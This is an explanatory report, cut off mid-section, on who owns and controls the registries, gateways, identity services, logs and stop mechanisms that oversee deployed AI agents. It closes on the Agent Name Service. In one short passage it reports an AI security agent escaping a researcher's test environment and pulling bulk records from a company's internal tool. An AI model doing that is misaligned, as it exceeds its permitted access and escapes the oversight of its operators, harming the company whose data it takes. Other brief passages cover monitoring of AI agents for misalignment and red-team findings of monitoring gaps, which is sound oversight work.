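# Who should own the chokepoints that oversee deployed AI agents

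## What is an oversight chokepoint, and what does it mean to own one?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as buying goods, writing code or sending messages, with little step-by-step human direction. Most agents in use today are built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the loop that turns such a model into an agent, in which the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model plans again.

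While an agent works inside one company, that company can watch it and switch it off. But when it deals with agents that belong to someone else, neither side can inspect or halt the whole exchange. Shared software and services called oversight layers can fill part of that gap by identifying agents, permitting or refusing their actions, keeping records and cutting off agents that misbehave. An oversight layer that many agents must pass through is a chokepoint, and whoever runs it can watch or block them.

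Companies, non-profit foundations, governments and users could all own such a layer. None has done so for long, so most of the evidence comes from older shared infrastructure: the encryption library OpenSSL, the projects of the Linux Foundation, the programming language PHP, the organisations that certify websites' identities, and CVE, the public list of software vulnerabilities.

### What an oversight layer does

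*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares agent safety to road safety. Work on the model itself corresponds to driver training. Oversight layers are more like traffic lights and speed cameras, which are outside the car and apply to every driver, trained or not.

Chan and colleagues divide the work of oversight into three functions, while *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) divides it into four "pillars": shared protocols, registration and discovery, vetting, and governance. To think about ownership, it helps to sort the work by what the person in charge of a layer can do to an agent, which gives five jobs.

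Identifying an agent means establishing which agent is acting and for whom. Permitting means deciding, before an action takes effect, whether the agent may take it. Recording means keeping an account of what happened. Judging means checking the agent's conduct against a rule, either in advance, such as when certifying that an agent is fit to handle purchases, or afterwards, when two parties disagree. Stopping means refusing the agent's next action, withdrawing its credentials or halting it altogether.

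Judging is easy to overlook because the software that permits an action also produces a kind of verdict. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) argue in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that judging should be kept separate from permitting, because a company checking whether a system really blocked a payment learns little from that system's own report.

### Seeing and blocking

Political scientists described this kind of power before anyone applied the idea to AI agents. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) asked how the United States could punish foreign firms that had no presence on its soil. Their answer starts with how networks grow. New members tend to connect to whoever already has many connections, and a service becomes more valuable as more people use it, so traffic comes to flow through a few hubs. To displace a hub, a rival needs both a better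 service and a large number of users who switch at roughly the same time. They add that the pull towards a single hub is strong even when a non-profit runs the network. Handing a hub to a foundation therefore changes who holds the power without removing it.

Authority over a hub gives two kinds of advantage. The first is the ability to gather information from what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. The second is the ability to limit or penalise other people's use of the hub, which they call the "chokepoint effect".

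A government can have the power to monitor a network without the power to exclude others from it. In financial messaging, where banks depend on the SWIFT network to arrange transfers, the United States and its allies could both read the traffic and cut a country off. In internet communications, the United States could oblige the hub companies to hand over information, but it lacked the domestic institutions to demand that they exclude another state. It held the same sort of position in both networks, but the law determined how much it could use that position.

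Farrell and Newman wrote about states. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the condition more broadly, as one in which "an actor" exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. That definition could include a company or a foundation, which seems fair. A company lacks a state's courts and sanctions law, but if it runs the hub, it can look at the traffic without a court order.

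For AI agents, the everyday sense of "chokepoint" is more useful. It refers to the place itself, whether its operator can see what passes through, block it, or do both. A place is a chokepoint when it is hard to go around. If a hospital picks a product from among twenty competing vendors, that product is a chokepoint only for the hospital's own agents.

### One order, layer by layer

Suppose a hospital runs a purchasing agent and a medical distributor runs a sales agent. One night the stock of nitrile gloves falls too low, and the purchasing agent sets out to order 2,000 boxes. (This is a little ahead of current practice. Reid and colleagues, who consulted firms in mid-2026, found that most kept their agents indoors or gave the outward-facing ones narrow duties, and that few deliberately connected agents to one another.)

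Before placing an order, the agent sends its instructions and the stock figures to a language model, which usually runs on another company's servers. That company, the model provider, handles everything the agent sends, though its contract may limit what it keeps or reads. The provider can also stop answering, which would leave the agent unable to plan.

Next the agent has to find the distributor. It looks in a registry, a list of recognised agents or tools that others consult before trusting one. The Agent Name Service is one design for a registry. The registry's operator can see that someone at the hospital wanted a glove supplier, but not what the hospital then bought. The operator can block this sale, and any other that depends on a fresh look-up, by removing the distributor from the list.

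The registry entry leads to the sales agent's own description of itself. In A2A, a Google protocol that agents use to talk to each other, this description is an Agent Card, a small file with the agent's name, address and skills. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that the agent's publisher writes the card and no third party checks it. The hospital wants better proof, and a certificate provides some. A certificate is a file that ties a cryptographic key to a named holder, who can prove possession of the matching secret key. The organisation that issues and signs it is a certificate authority, or CA. Browsers and operating systems each keep a list of the CAs they trust, with rules for staying on it. The list and its rules are called a root program. *AI Identity* stresses that a certificate, even a flawless one, can establish who the agent is but not what it will do next.

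The CA never sees the glove order, but it can revoke the distributor's certificate, which means withdrawing it before it expires. This gives the CA the power to block the distributor in principle, but the *Glossary* of Let's Encrypt, one of the web's CAs, notes that revocation doesn't work in many situations. One way of checking for revocation also let the CA observe who was visiting which sites, because the browser asked the CA whether a site's certificate was still good. Let's Encrypt no longer offers that service. A registry or CA for agents that answered a live query before every transaction would collect the same kind of information about hospitals and their suppliers.

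The order leaves through the hospital's gateway, a server between the agent and the tools or services it uses, which can inspect and refuse requests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that gateways are appealing because a company can enforce permissions and match up logs across a whole fleet of agents without altering any of them. The gateway's operator can see the item, quantity, price and delivery address, and can refuse any of it. Oswal and Cadeddu insist on this level of detail because a rule that lets an agent reach the payments system doesn't specify which payments it may make. Some gateways can also act on the agent itself. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes one called OpenShell, which quarantines an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its software boundary. The distributor also has a gateway, which may refuse the order. If both firms rent their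 gateways from the same vendor, that vendor may be able to see both sides of the sale. A vendor in this position across a few thousand hospitals has a chokepoint.

Now suppose the order mistakenly goes through for 20,000 boxes. The hospital notices at midnight and wants to stop its agent. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) counts six sites at which someone can halt a running agent: the model, the agent's connections to tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the electricity supply. Different parties usually control these sites, and acting at only one of them is not enough. A program that loses one tool may try another, and instructions already issued may still go through after the model stops. The distributor's agent is unaffected. A halt at any of the six sites also doesn't undo an order or a payment already placed. Undoing one takes a separate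 arrangement, which Chan and colleagues call a rollback, and in this case the distributor would have to cooperate.

In the morning each side produces its log. Oswal and Cadeddu think a log is adequate for debugging but not for a dispute if the party whose conduct it records also writes, stores and displays it. Their company, Aurite AI, is piloting a product that signs each record, links it mathematically to the earlier ones and lets the customer check the result with independent software. They concede that an operator with access to both the database and the signing keys could still rewrite the history, and that only someone with an earlier copy would have evidence of it.

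A transparency log addresses that weakness by making the record public. It accepts new entries and exposes any attempt to remove or alter old ones. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, in which CAs submit website certificates to public logs. Anyone may query the logs, and independent monitors check that each later version still contains everything in the earlier one. Hospitals would not want their purchases in such a log, but registry entries and agents' certificates are better candidates because they are meant to be visible to strangers.

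Somebody still has to judge who was at fault for the extra 18,000 boxes. That may be an arbitrator named in the contract, a court, or the registry's operator, if the registry's rules let it penalise an agent that inflates orders. Whoever decides sees only what the logs preserved, and is too late to block anything except the next order.

### Five rights of ownership

The owner of a layer is whoever holds the decisive rights over it. There are five such rights, and different parties may hold them. The table shows one plausible arrangement for the registry in this story.

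| Right | What its holder decides | Possible holder for the hospital's registry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Who may offer a service under the registry's name and web address | A foundation |
| Rules | The technical specification, and the conditions for listing and removal | A committee of engineers from member companies |
| Running service | Servers, staff and records, including the look-ups | A cloud company under contract |
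| Funding | How much money arrives, and whether it continues | A handful of large AI companies |
| Off switch | Whether an entry, or the whole registry, goes on working | The cloud company's staff for one entry; the makers of popular agents for the whole |

The cloud company in the third row is the operator, the organisation that runs the live service rather than the one that writes its specification. As for the last row, if the makers of the most popular purchasing agents ship an update that ignores the registry, the registry loses its traffic even though it keeps its name, rules, servers and budget.

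Certificate Transparency already works roughly like this. Its specification is public. According to Certificate Transparency, the organisers want many logs, run by different organisations in different jurisdictions. But browser makers decide which logs count and how many of them must have accepted a certificate. Chrome and Safari require receipts from at least two. A log dropped from the approved list can keep working perfectly but is of very little use. Browser makers have this control without having to run the logs, although the separation is less clean than it looks because engineers at Google, which makes Chrome, started the project.

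The off switch can itself be split into the technical ability to stop something and the authority to order it stopped. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department directed the AI company Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and Fable 5 did not return worldwide until July 1. As Perez points out, Anthropic had the means to cut access, but the parties disputed who should have the authority. A purchasing agent built on Fable 5 would have stopped ordering gloves because of a decision in which neither the hospital nor the distributor took part. The EU's AI Act splits the two differently, requiring a stop button or something similar in high-risk systems but, as Perez notes, giving no public authority power over it.

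Open-source software gives users a possible escape if they dislike the direction set by a project's maintainer, a person with authority to review and accept changes. Anyone may make a fork, an independent copy of the code under different control. Forking is a real check on whoever controls the code, but a weaker one on whoever runs a live registry, because the copy does not come with the original's name or the thousands of agents that consult the original every night.

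### Charities and trade associations

The holder of the name is often a foundation, a non-profit that also manages the shared project's money and legal affairs. In the United States, "non-profit" covers several legal forms, and the two that matter most here are named after paragraphs of the tax code.

A 501(c)(3) organisation is a charity. According to the Internal Revenue Service, it must operate exclusively for exempt purposes and must not serve private interests. Donations to it are tax-deductible. It may not take part in election campaigns or make lobbying a substantial part of its activities. The Internet Security Research Group, which runs Let's Encrypt, has this form.

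A 501(c)(6) organisation is a business league, such as a trade association. It promotes its members' common business interest, and the IRS allows it to lobby for that purpose. That interest must be shared by a whole line of business, so a group for sellers of one brand does not qualify. The Linux Foundation is a 501(c)(6) organisation, and it houses the Agentic AI Foundation, which holds several projects that agents rely on.

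Neither form may pay out its earnings to private holders, but this restriction does not prove that either is neutral. Under the law, a trade association is supposed to serve its members' shared commercial interest, and the hospital in the example, as a buyer, may not be a member. A charity has a broader duty, but its tax status alone does not give the hospital a seat on the board or a right of appeal. The IRS also distinguishes improving conditions for a line of business from performing particular services for individual persons, so a trade association that ran a live service, such as a paid registry for its members, might have to consider carefully which it was doing.

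### Three ways for an owner to fail

A body is captured when it is controlled by the interests it is meant to restrain or treat neutrally. A funder's presence on the board is grounds for suspicion but doesn't prove capture. Better evidence comes from decisions where the funders wanted one thing and the rules or the other users called for another. For example, the registry would show capture if it removed a small distributor for reporting a security breach late but kept a large funder's sales agent listed after the same lapse. Capture is harder to detect when the funders wrote the rules to suit themselves, because each decision then looks correct. Detecting it requires looking at who proposed each rule change and who gained from it.

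Underfunding means having too little money or too few people to do the work that users depend on. A small budget doesn't by itself show underfunding, since a small, stable piece of software may need little money. Signs of underfunding include unopened vulnerability reports, overdue audits, and a single maintainer who looks after the code in the evenings. In the example, a thief copies the distributor's secret key on a Friday and the hospital reports it within the hour, but the registry has no one on duty until Monday.

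Accountability is a duty to explain decisions to someone who can reverse them or impose a penalty. We can test for it by taking one decision, such as the removal of the distributor, and asking who must receive the reasons, who can overturn it, and how soon. If only the people who made the decision can overturn it, they are not accountable. Publishing everything does not make them accountable, because a transparency log lets the distributor prove that the operator removed it but does not restore it to the list. Giving the switch to a public body is not enough by itself either. In June 2026 the government justified its directive by pointing to a way around the models' safeguards, but according to Perez it disclosed no specific national-security finding and did not publish the directive, so a hospital that lost its model that day had very little to appeal against.

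## Who runs the oversight layers for AI agents today?

Many of the oversight layers in use at the end of 2026 resemble the hospital's imaginary registry, where a foundation holds the name and a cloud company runs the servers. Foundations mostly hold specifications and open-source code, and companies mostly run the services that agents pass through. One public registry is an exception, because a foundation project also maintains the live service. No foundation is involved in the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own models.

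### The Agentic AI Foundation

The Linux Foundation announced the Agentic AI Foundation on December 9, 2025, with projects from three companies. Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which sets out how agents connect to tools and data. Block, a payments company, gave goose, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers. OpenAI gave AGENTS.md, a format for instructions to coding agents working on a particular piece of software.

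MCP matters most for oversight because so many agents act through it. To let agents use its product, a company sets up an MCP server, a program that lists available actions and carries out the ones an agent requests. The hospital could set one up for its stock system, and the purchasing agent would use it to count the gloves. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. About a year later, the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) counted more than 10,000 published servers, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, which compete with Anthropic's Claude, all supported the protocol.

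Google launched A2A, the protocol for agents that talk to each other, in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation that June (Linux Foundation, 2025). A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation on August 17, 2026. *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (Axios, 2026) describes this as a move from the Linux Foundation's broader portfolio to its specialist body for agents, so the parent organisation stayed the same. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives an example of MCP and A2A working together, in which a restaurant's agent checks the inventory through MCP and gets quotes from suppliers' agents through A2A. The glove order would use the two protocols in the same way.

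The Agentic AI Foundation also took in two gateways. The networking company Solo.io created the first, agentgateway (Linux Foundation, 2025), gave it to the Linux Foundation in August 2025 and moved it to the Agentic AI Foundation in June 2026. It can route MCP and A2A messages as well as requests to language models, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *agentgateway Joins AAIF as an Open Gateway for Agentic AI Infrastructure* (2026). The second, Agent Router, came about because Bloomberg's engineers had to handle a different request format and different credentials for every model provider. They took the problem to the developers of Envoy, an open-source program that relays network traffic. Agent Router joined the foundation in September 2026.

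Four more projects joined the Agentic AI Foundation on October 22. Anthropic contributed Agent Skills, a format for packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when a task needs them. OpenAI contributed Open Responses, a common format for sending requests to language models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, contributed OpenEnv, which helps developers build practice environments for training agents. Alibaba contributed OpenSandbox, which runs agents' code in a closed-off space. The foundation then had ten projects, up from three (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

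*Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that OpenAI modelled Open Responses on its own interface. Developers can therefore move software written for OpenAI's models to another provider without major changes. They can move software to OpenAI just as easily, so OpenAI can still benefit from having given Open Responses away.

Most of the ten projects listed on the Agentic AI Foundation's *Projects* page help developers build agents or make different companies' products work together. Controlling agents' traffic is a main purpose of only the two gateways, though OpenSandbox can help contain an agent. None of the ten is a service for judging disputes or stopping someone else's agent.

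Membership grew faster than the list of projects. The foundation started with 49 members, including eight in the top tier: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 97 more at once in February. There were 247 members by August 13 and 305 by October 22. (The October announcement gives the quarter's additions as both 60 and 58, but EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Reaches 305 Members as Quarterly Counts Diverge* (2026) shows that 58 fits the August total.) The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) lists the Royal Bank of Canada, the Gates Foundation, Mozilla and the US standards agency NIST among its recent members. An organisation that joins wants a part in the work but doesn't necessarily run any of the software.

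Some related Linux Foundation projects are not among the Agentic AI Foundation's ten. One is AGNTCY, a set of tools that let agents find, identify and message each other. Cisco gave it to the Linux Foundation in July 2025, according to Open Source For You's *Linux Foundation Strengthens Open Source Agentic AI With Solo.io’s Agentgateway*. One of its developers at Cisco told the Linux Foundation that the team thought large systems of agents would not work unless someone treated discovery and communication as central problems. AGNTCY overlaps with A2A and with several registries.

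### Shared protocols, separate services

In an October keynote, Manik Surtani, the foundation's chief technology officer, argued for this kind of ownership: "A protocol owned by one vendor is private property" (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four New Open Agent Projects*). This is a good argument for taking a specification out of one company's hands, but it is little help in deciding who should run a live service, because a protocol has no servers of its own. When the purchasing agent queries the stock system through MCP, the message goes from one piece of the hospital's software to another, and the foundation doesn't see it and can't block it.

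The companies that host the servers may be able to do both. One is Cloudflare, which runs a large network that speeds up and protects websites. When the foundation launched, the company's chief technology officer said that developers had used Cloudflare to build and deploy many of the MCP servers reachable over the internet.

A2A follows the same pattern. Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and AWS all offer to host agents that use it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). Huawei has made A2A the standard way for Celia, the assistant built into its HarmonyOS operating system, to hand tasks to agents inside apps. If Celia stopped sending tasks to an app, the foundation's ownership of A2A would do little to help the app's developer, because Huawei would still control Celia even though the protocol was free to use.

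People who write a specification affect oversight because they decide what a message can carry. The first stable version of A2A, in March 2026, added signatures to Agent Cards, the files in which agents describe themselves, so a recipient can now detect a forged or altered card. However, Montenegro (2026) observes in *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization* that the signature doesn't show whether the agent has permission to use the skills on the card. MCP's text has also had many contributors. Its two lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), count more than 2,500 in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, though Soria Parra works at Anthropic, where MCP began.

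The official MCP Registry, a public list of MCP servers, is the exception to the pattern because a foundation project does some of an operator's work as well as maintaining a specification. A working group within the MCP project maintains the registry, and publishers supply their own entries. The group's duties include checks on who is publishing and tools for moderation, according to the Model Context Protocol project.

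### Who vouches for an agent

Companies design and run most of the services that give agents an identity. In Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, a customer creates each agent's identity from a reusable template and must name a sponsor. The sponsor is a person or group responsible for the agent's purpose and for deciding when to retire it. Entra logs what the agent does under the agent's own identity, so an auditor can tell its actions from an employee's.

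*Law at the Speed of AI* ranks Entra among the most mature services of this kind, but notes that the sponsor's name, the agent's permissions and the logs all stay inside the customer's own account. The distributor therefore can't check who answers for the hospital's purchasing agent, or whether the hospital has already switched it off. Stressing this gap helps the paper's case for an independent registry that would fill it, but the gap follows directly from where Microsoft keeps the records.

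Many companies compete to provide oversight layers for AI agents. AWS opened a preview of its Agent Registry in April 2026, and the identity company Okta made Okta for AI Agents generally available the same month. WSO2, a software company, sells a service that covers agents wherever they run and can suspend them immediately. Montenegro, an industry analyst, describes a crowded market that large security firms are also entering through acquisitions. Palo Alto Networks paid about $25 billion for the identity company CyberArk, partly because of AI agents.

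SPIFFE, by contrast, is an open standard for giving running programs an identity, and it has no central service. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a branch of the Linux Foundation for software that runs in data centres, hosts the standard. Each organisation issues identities to the programs on its own machines, and those identities are valid at another organisation only if it has agreed to recognise them. The hospital and the distributor could make such an agreement without asking anyone's permission.

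Montenegro argues that cloud companies cooperate on verifying agents' identities because none of them loses customers by doing so. They all support SPIFFE, and AWS accepts Entra identities. But Montenegro argues that each company keeps its own list of a customer's agents, with their permissions and logs, because the list makes it harder for the customer to leave. Montenegro expects this to continue unless regulators require the systems to work together.

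One episode from 2026 supports the prediction. On May 27, a group that began at the security startup Zenity launched the Agent Control Standard, an open specification for checking an agent's actions before they take effect. Six days later, Microsoft released the Agent Control Specification, which is similar but incompatible. Such rivalries don't always last. IBM's protocol for communication between agents competed with A2A until it merged into A2A in August 2025. That merger fits Montenegro's account because it concerned messages rather than permissions, but it also shows how quickly companies can settle on one standard when they want to.

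Web networks run another kind of identity check. An agent's developer publishes a public key, the agent signs its web requests with the matching secret key, and a network such as Cloudflare verifies the signature before the request reaches a website. The signature format comes from work at the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open standards body. Cloudflare decides which agents to recognise, while website owners choose which to admit.

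### Gateways, rules and records

Several companies often maintain a gateway's code together. Agent Router has nine maintainers, who come from Bloomberg, Nutanix, AMD, Tetrate and Netflix, and no company has a majority. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Envoy AI Gateway becomes Agent Router and joins AAIF* (2026) lists 132 contributors and eleven public adopters. Each adopter runs its own copy or pays someone to run one. The maintainers can improve the code, but their role doesn't let them see the traffic of adopters such as Bloomberg.

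NVIDIA wrote OpenShell and released it as open source. OpenShell runs each agent in a sandbox and passes every outgoing connection to a supervisor program, which checks it against a policy. The agent never holds real passwords, only placeholders that the supervisor replaces with the real ones for approved destinations. If the supervisor disconnects, the agent freezes. A companion hardware design, Sentry, uses a separate processor to quarantine agents. More than 100 organisations are working with the platform, but each writes its own policy. A policy that only approves connections to a distributor wouldn't catch an agent ordering 18,000 extra boxes from it.

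A policy engine can make finer decisions. It checks a request against written rules and returns an answer such as allow or deny. A widely used example is Open Policy Agent, which is not an AI agent despite its name. The CNCF holds the project, but each company runs its own copy with its own rules, so the foundation has no say in whether the hospital may order gloves.

For records, the newest shared specification is TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence). OPAQUE, a company that sells secure computing, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and gave it to the Linux Foundation on August 25, 2026. A TRACE record links the software that ran, the policies in force, the type of data involved and the tools the agent used. It relies on processors that measure the software they load and sign a statement about it. The signing key stays inside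 the chip, so the record would be harder for an operator to fake than an ordinary log. People relying on the record would then have to place more trust in the chip makers, two of which helped write the specification. TRACE could help the hospital prove which rules applied on the night of the mistaken order, though it couldn't prove that the rules were sensible.

AI companies also monitor the agents that run on their models. The same company usually writes the rules, runs the monitoring system and decides how to respond to alerts. The evaluation group METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) that outside reviewers had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitors every evaluation and every run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) for models at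 least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

| Layer | Who holds the specification or code | Who runs it live |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Agentic AI Foundation | Companies with MCP servers, and their hosts |
| Official MCP Registry | Agentic AI Foundation, through MCP | A working group of the MCP project maintains it |
| A2A | Agentic AI Foundation | Cloud companies, Huawei and other users |
| Entra Agent ID, Okta and rivals | Each vendor | Mostly the same vendor |
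| SPIFFE | CNCF | Each organisation that uses it |
| agentgateway, Agent Router | Agentic AI Foundation | Each user, or a vendor it hires |
| OpenShell | NVIDIA, as open source | Each user |
| Open Policy Agent | CNCF | Each user |
| Signed-agent checks | Internet Engineering Task Force, for the signatures | Cloudflare and other web networks |
| TRACE | Linux Foundation | Data centres with suitable chips |
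| Monitoring by AI companies | Each AI company | The same company |

### Which layers are hard to avoid

MCP has the strongest adoption figures. According to *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic put monthly downloads of MCP's software kits at more than 700 million in November 2026, up from about 90 million a year earlier. Downloads exaggerate the number of users, because automated systems fetch the same package each time they rebuild a program. But use has grown quickly too. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that ChatGPT users generated 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August as in January. A software company that refused to support MCP would make its product harder for most popular agents to use.

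Even so, MCP is not a chokepoint in the sense used here. A change to the specification could eventually affect every agent that uses it, but the maintainers can't single out the hospital's agent and stop it immediately.

The makers of popular MCP servers may have more immediate influence. On December 5, 2026, AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* listed 78,140 servers and had installation figures for 24,806. Ten listings accounted for about 65% of the measured installations. This is only a rough guide to how much agents depend on those ten, because the other two thirds of the listings have no usable figures and an installed package may go unused.

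Gateways and policy engines are the easiest layers to replace. A hospital that dislikes agentgateway can install Agent Router, or copy agentgateway's code and change it. It would have to rewrite some settings but wouldn't need the distributor's consent. SPIFFE is also open to anyone with the staff to run it. TRACE is too new to have become a requirement.

A customer can easily refuse an identity service at the start, but leaving is harder once hundreds of its agents have sponsors, permissions and years of logs in one vendor's system. Customers can't avoid an AI company's monitoring while they use its models, but they can switch to another company's models. With Agent Router, the technical part of the switch can be as simple as changing a model's name, though the hospital would still want to test whether the new model orders gloves as reliably as the old one.

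Signed-agent checks are harder to escape because the website chooses the network, not the agent's owner. Cloudflare serves roughly a fifth of all websites. If it refuses to recognise the hospital's purchasing agent, the hospital can't get round the refusal by hiring one of Cloudflare's competitors. It would have to persuade Cloudflare or each website owner, or buy its gloves elsewhere.

The MCP Registry is a borderline chokepoint. Companies can build private registries from its entries, so an agent doesn't have to consult the official one before every task. But the Model Context Protocol (2025) project designed it as the single source for those private registries, so a wrongful removal there could spread to many of them.

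## How does an agent registry work, and who inside it holds the power?

For anyone to rely on a registry's entry for the hospital's purchasing agent, someone has to check who controls the agent, issue and record its credentials, and withdraw them if something goes wrong. The Agent Name Service (ANS) assigns these tasks to separate roles, so we can ask what the holder of each role could do to the hospital.

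The Agent Name Service (ANS) gives every agent a name based on a domain name, the kind that identifies a website. Narajala and three co-authors proposed it in *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), and Courtney, Narajala and colleagues revised the design in a draft, *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (2026). The draft's first author works at GoDaddy, a company that sells domain names. ANS became a Linux Foundation project on November 10, 2026, with the support of eleven organisations.

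CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* describes an incident that shows the problem ANS is meant to solve. On October 30, an AI security agent that had escaped from a researcher's test environment pulled records in bulk from an internal sales tool at WorkOS, a company that makes login software. WorkOS learned whose agent it was only because the researcher wrote in. ANS couldn't have identified an unregistered agent, so it would have helped only if WorkOS turned such agents away. As more companies do that, every agent depends more on whoever grants registrations.

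### Registering the purchasing agent

Suppose the hospital runs its agent at `purchasing.hospital.example`. The hospital creates its own cryptographic key pairs, keeps the private keys, and applies to a registration authority, the organisation that admits agents to ANS. The application needs only a domain, a version number, at least one address where the agent can receive messages, and a request for an identity certificate.

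The registration authority first checks that the hospital controls the domain by asking it to publish a particular value on its web server or in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book. Only someone who controls the domain should be able to do either.

The agent then gets two certificates. The server certificate is an ordinary website certificate from a public certificate authority, and it stays the same when the agent's software changes. The identity certificate comes from a private certificate authority and includes the agent's version number and domain, as in `v1.0.0.purchasing.hospital.example`.

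Next, the registration authority signs a record of the registration and sends it to the transparency log. The record gives the agent's name and version, the fingerprints of both certificates, how the authority checked the domain, and which of its systems ran the check. Courtney and colleagues call this the point of no return, because nobody can edit the record afterwards.

Finally, the hospital publishes a set of DNS records that the authority has drawn up. These tell other agents where to find the purchasing agent's description, which server certificate to expect, and where to look in the log. (The details are still changing. Rudra (2026), in *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*, reports that the main records now follow the format of a separate project, DNS-AID, and that ANS adds only the pointer to the log. GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation* also puts the DNS records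 before the log entry.)

Any change to the agent's software or capabilities requires a new version number, a new registration and a new identity certificate. Under the draft, the old and new versions can run side by side for as long as the hospital likes. *Why the Agent Economy Needs a Digital Passport*, an earlier account by the draft's lead author, Courtney, describes a system that revokes the old version automatically after 24 to 72 hours. That would retire insecure software sooner, but it would take the decision away from the hospital.

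The log shows which version the hospital declared, which may differ from the one it is running. If an engineer changed the agent's instructions and didn't register the change, both certificates would still work. Sine (2026), GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, writes in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* that ANS lets a business verify that an agent's software matches its registered version, and would confirm what the agent is authorised to do. Both claims go further than the draft. Courtney and colleagues leave proof of the running software to future work, and Rudra notes that the system receiving a request must itself determine what the agent may do.

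To retire the agent, the hospital signs a revocation request. The authority invalidates the certificates, adds the revocation to the log and lists the DNS records to delete. Under the draft's target, the private CA's revocation lists should show the change within five minutes. Revocation is permanent, so the hospital would need a new registration to bring the agent back. The authority must also revoke a registration without a request if it finds that control of the domain has changed.

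### Five roles and three tiers

The draft defines five roles:

| Role | Job | Part in the glove order |
|---|---|---|
| Registration authority | Checks domains, arranges certificates, reports events to the log | Admits the hospital's and distributor's agents |
| Transparency log operator | Seals events into the log and signs its current state | Keeps the record of both registrations |
| Discovery service | Builds a searchable index of agents | Helps the hospital find a glove supplier |
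| Trust index provider | Scores agents, using the log and outside evidence | Might mark down a distributor with many disputes |
| Verifier | Checks an agent before dealing with it | Each company, when its agent meets the other's |

This arrangement keeps search separate from registration. The registration authority doesn't have to learn that the hospital is looking for gloves, although a discovery service might. Several discovery services can index the same events, so a distributor that one leaves out can still appear in others.

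The verifier chooses how thoroughly to check. When the purchasing agent contacts the sales agent, a Bronze check covers only the server certificate, as a web browser would. A Silver check also compares the certificate's fingerprint with the one in the distributor's DNS records, which works only if the distributor digitally signs those records. A Gold check also confirms that the registration is in the log.

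A Bronze check doesn't use the registration authority or the log, so the authority and the log's operator gain power as more companies insist on Gold. If the log is unreachable, the purchasing agent falls back to Silver and records the downgrade. This means an outage needn't stop the order, but an attacker who blocked access to the log could force the weaker check.

Courtney's earlier article uses the same three names differently, for badges that reflect how strictly someone has validated an agent's owner. That system would give whoever awards the badges the power to hold back a small distributor by refusing it Gold, whereas a hospital that sets its own tier decides how much evidence it wants.

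### What a bad registration authority could do

Courtney and colleagues identify two chokepoints in their own design: the registration authority, through which identities enter the system, and the transparency log, which provides the evidence.

A careless authority might skip the domain check and register a thief's agent under the distributor's name. The false entry would be public, so the distributor could find it if someone there was watching the log. Monitoring services can also compare live DNS records with the log, though the draft allows them up to 24 hours to detect a change. They can only report problems, and the authority is not allowed to act on a report from just one monitor. Once enough monitors agree and the authority confirms the problem itself, it can suppress the agent, a reversible step that removes it from search indexes.

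Even a careful authority could admit an impostor. The draft opens with a payment agent deciding whether to wire $50,000 to an invoicing agent at a look-alike domain. The impostor controls that domain, so it could pass the minimum checks for registration. Stronger evidence, such as a certificate naming the organisation or a Legal Entity Identifier (an international code for a company), is optional. A hospital could rely on ANS to detect the impostor only if it required this evidence or already knew the supplier's real domain.

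A government could also force an authority to revoke the hospital's agent, much as the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June. Anyone could then see in the log when the agent's status changed. But the draft doesn't require the authority to publish who gave the order or why. The draft's sample revocation gives only a routine reason, that the service is closing.

Bias would be the hardest failure to detect. Suppose the authority's owner also sells medical supplies and keeps a rival distributor's application waiting for three weeks. A registration enters the log only when it becomes active, so an application that ends before then leaves no entry. An auditor could therefore check every entry and find nothing wrong. A public list of applications, with dates and outcomes, would close much of this gap.

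### What a bad log operator could do

A structure called a Merkle tree protects the log. The operator's software computes a hash of each entry, a short string that changes if anything in the entry changes. It then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the process on the results until a single value remains, called the root. To make a checkpoint, the operator signs the root together with the number of entries.

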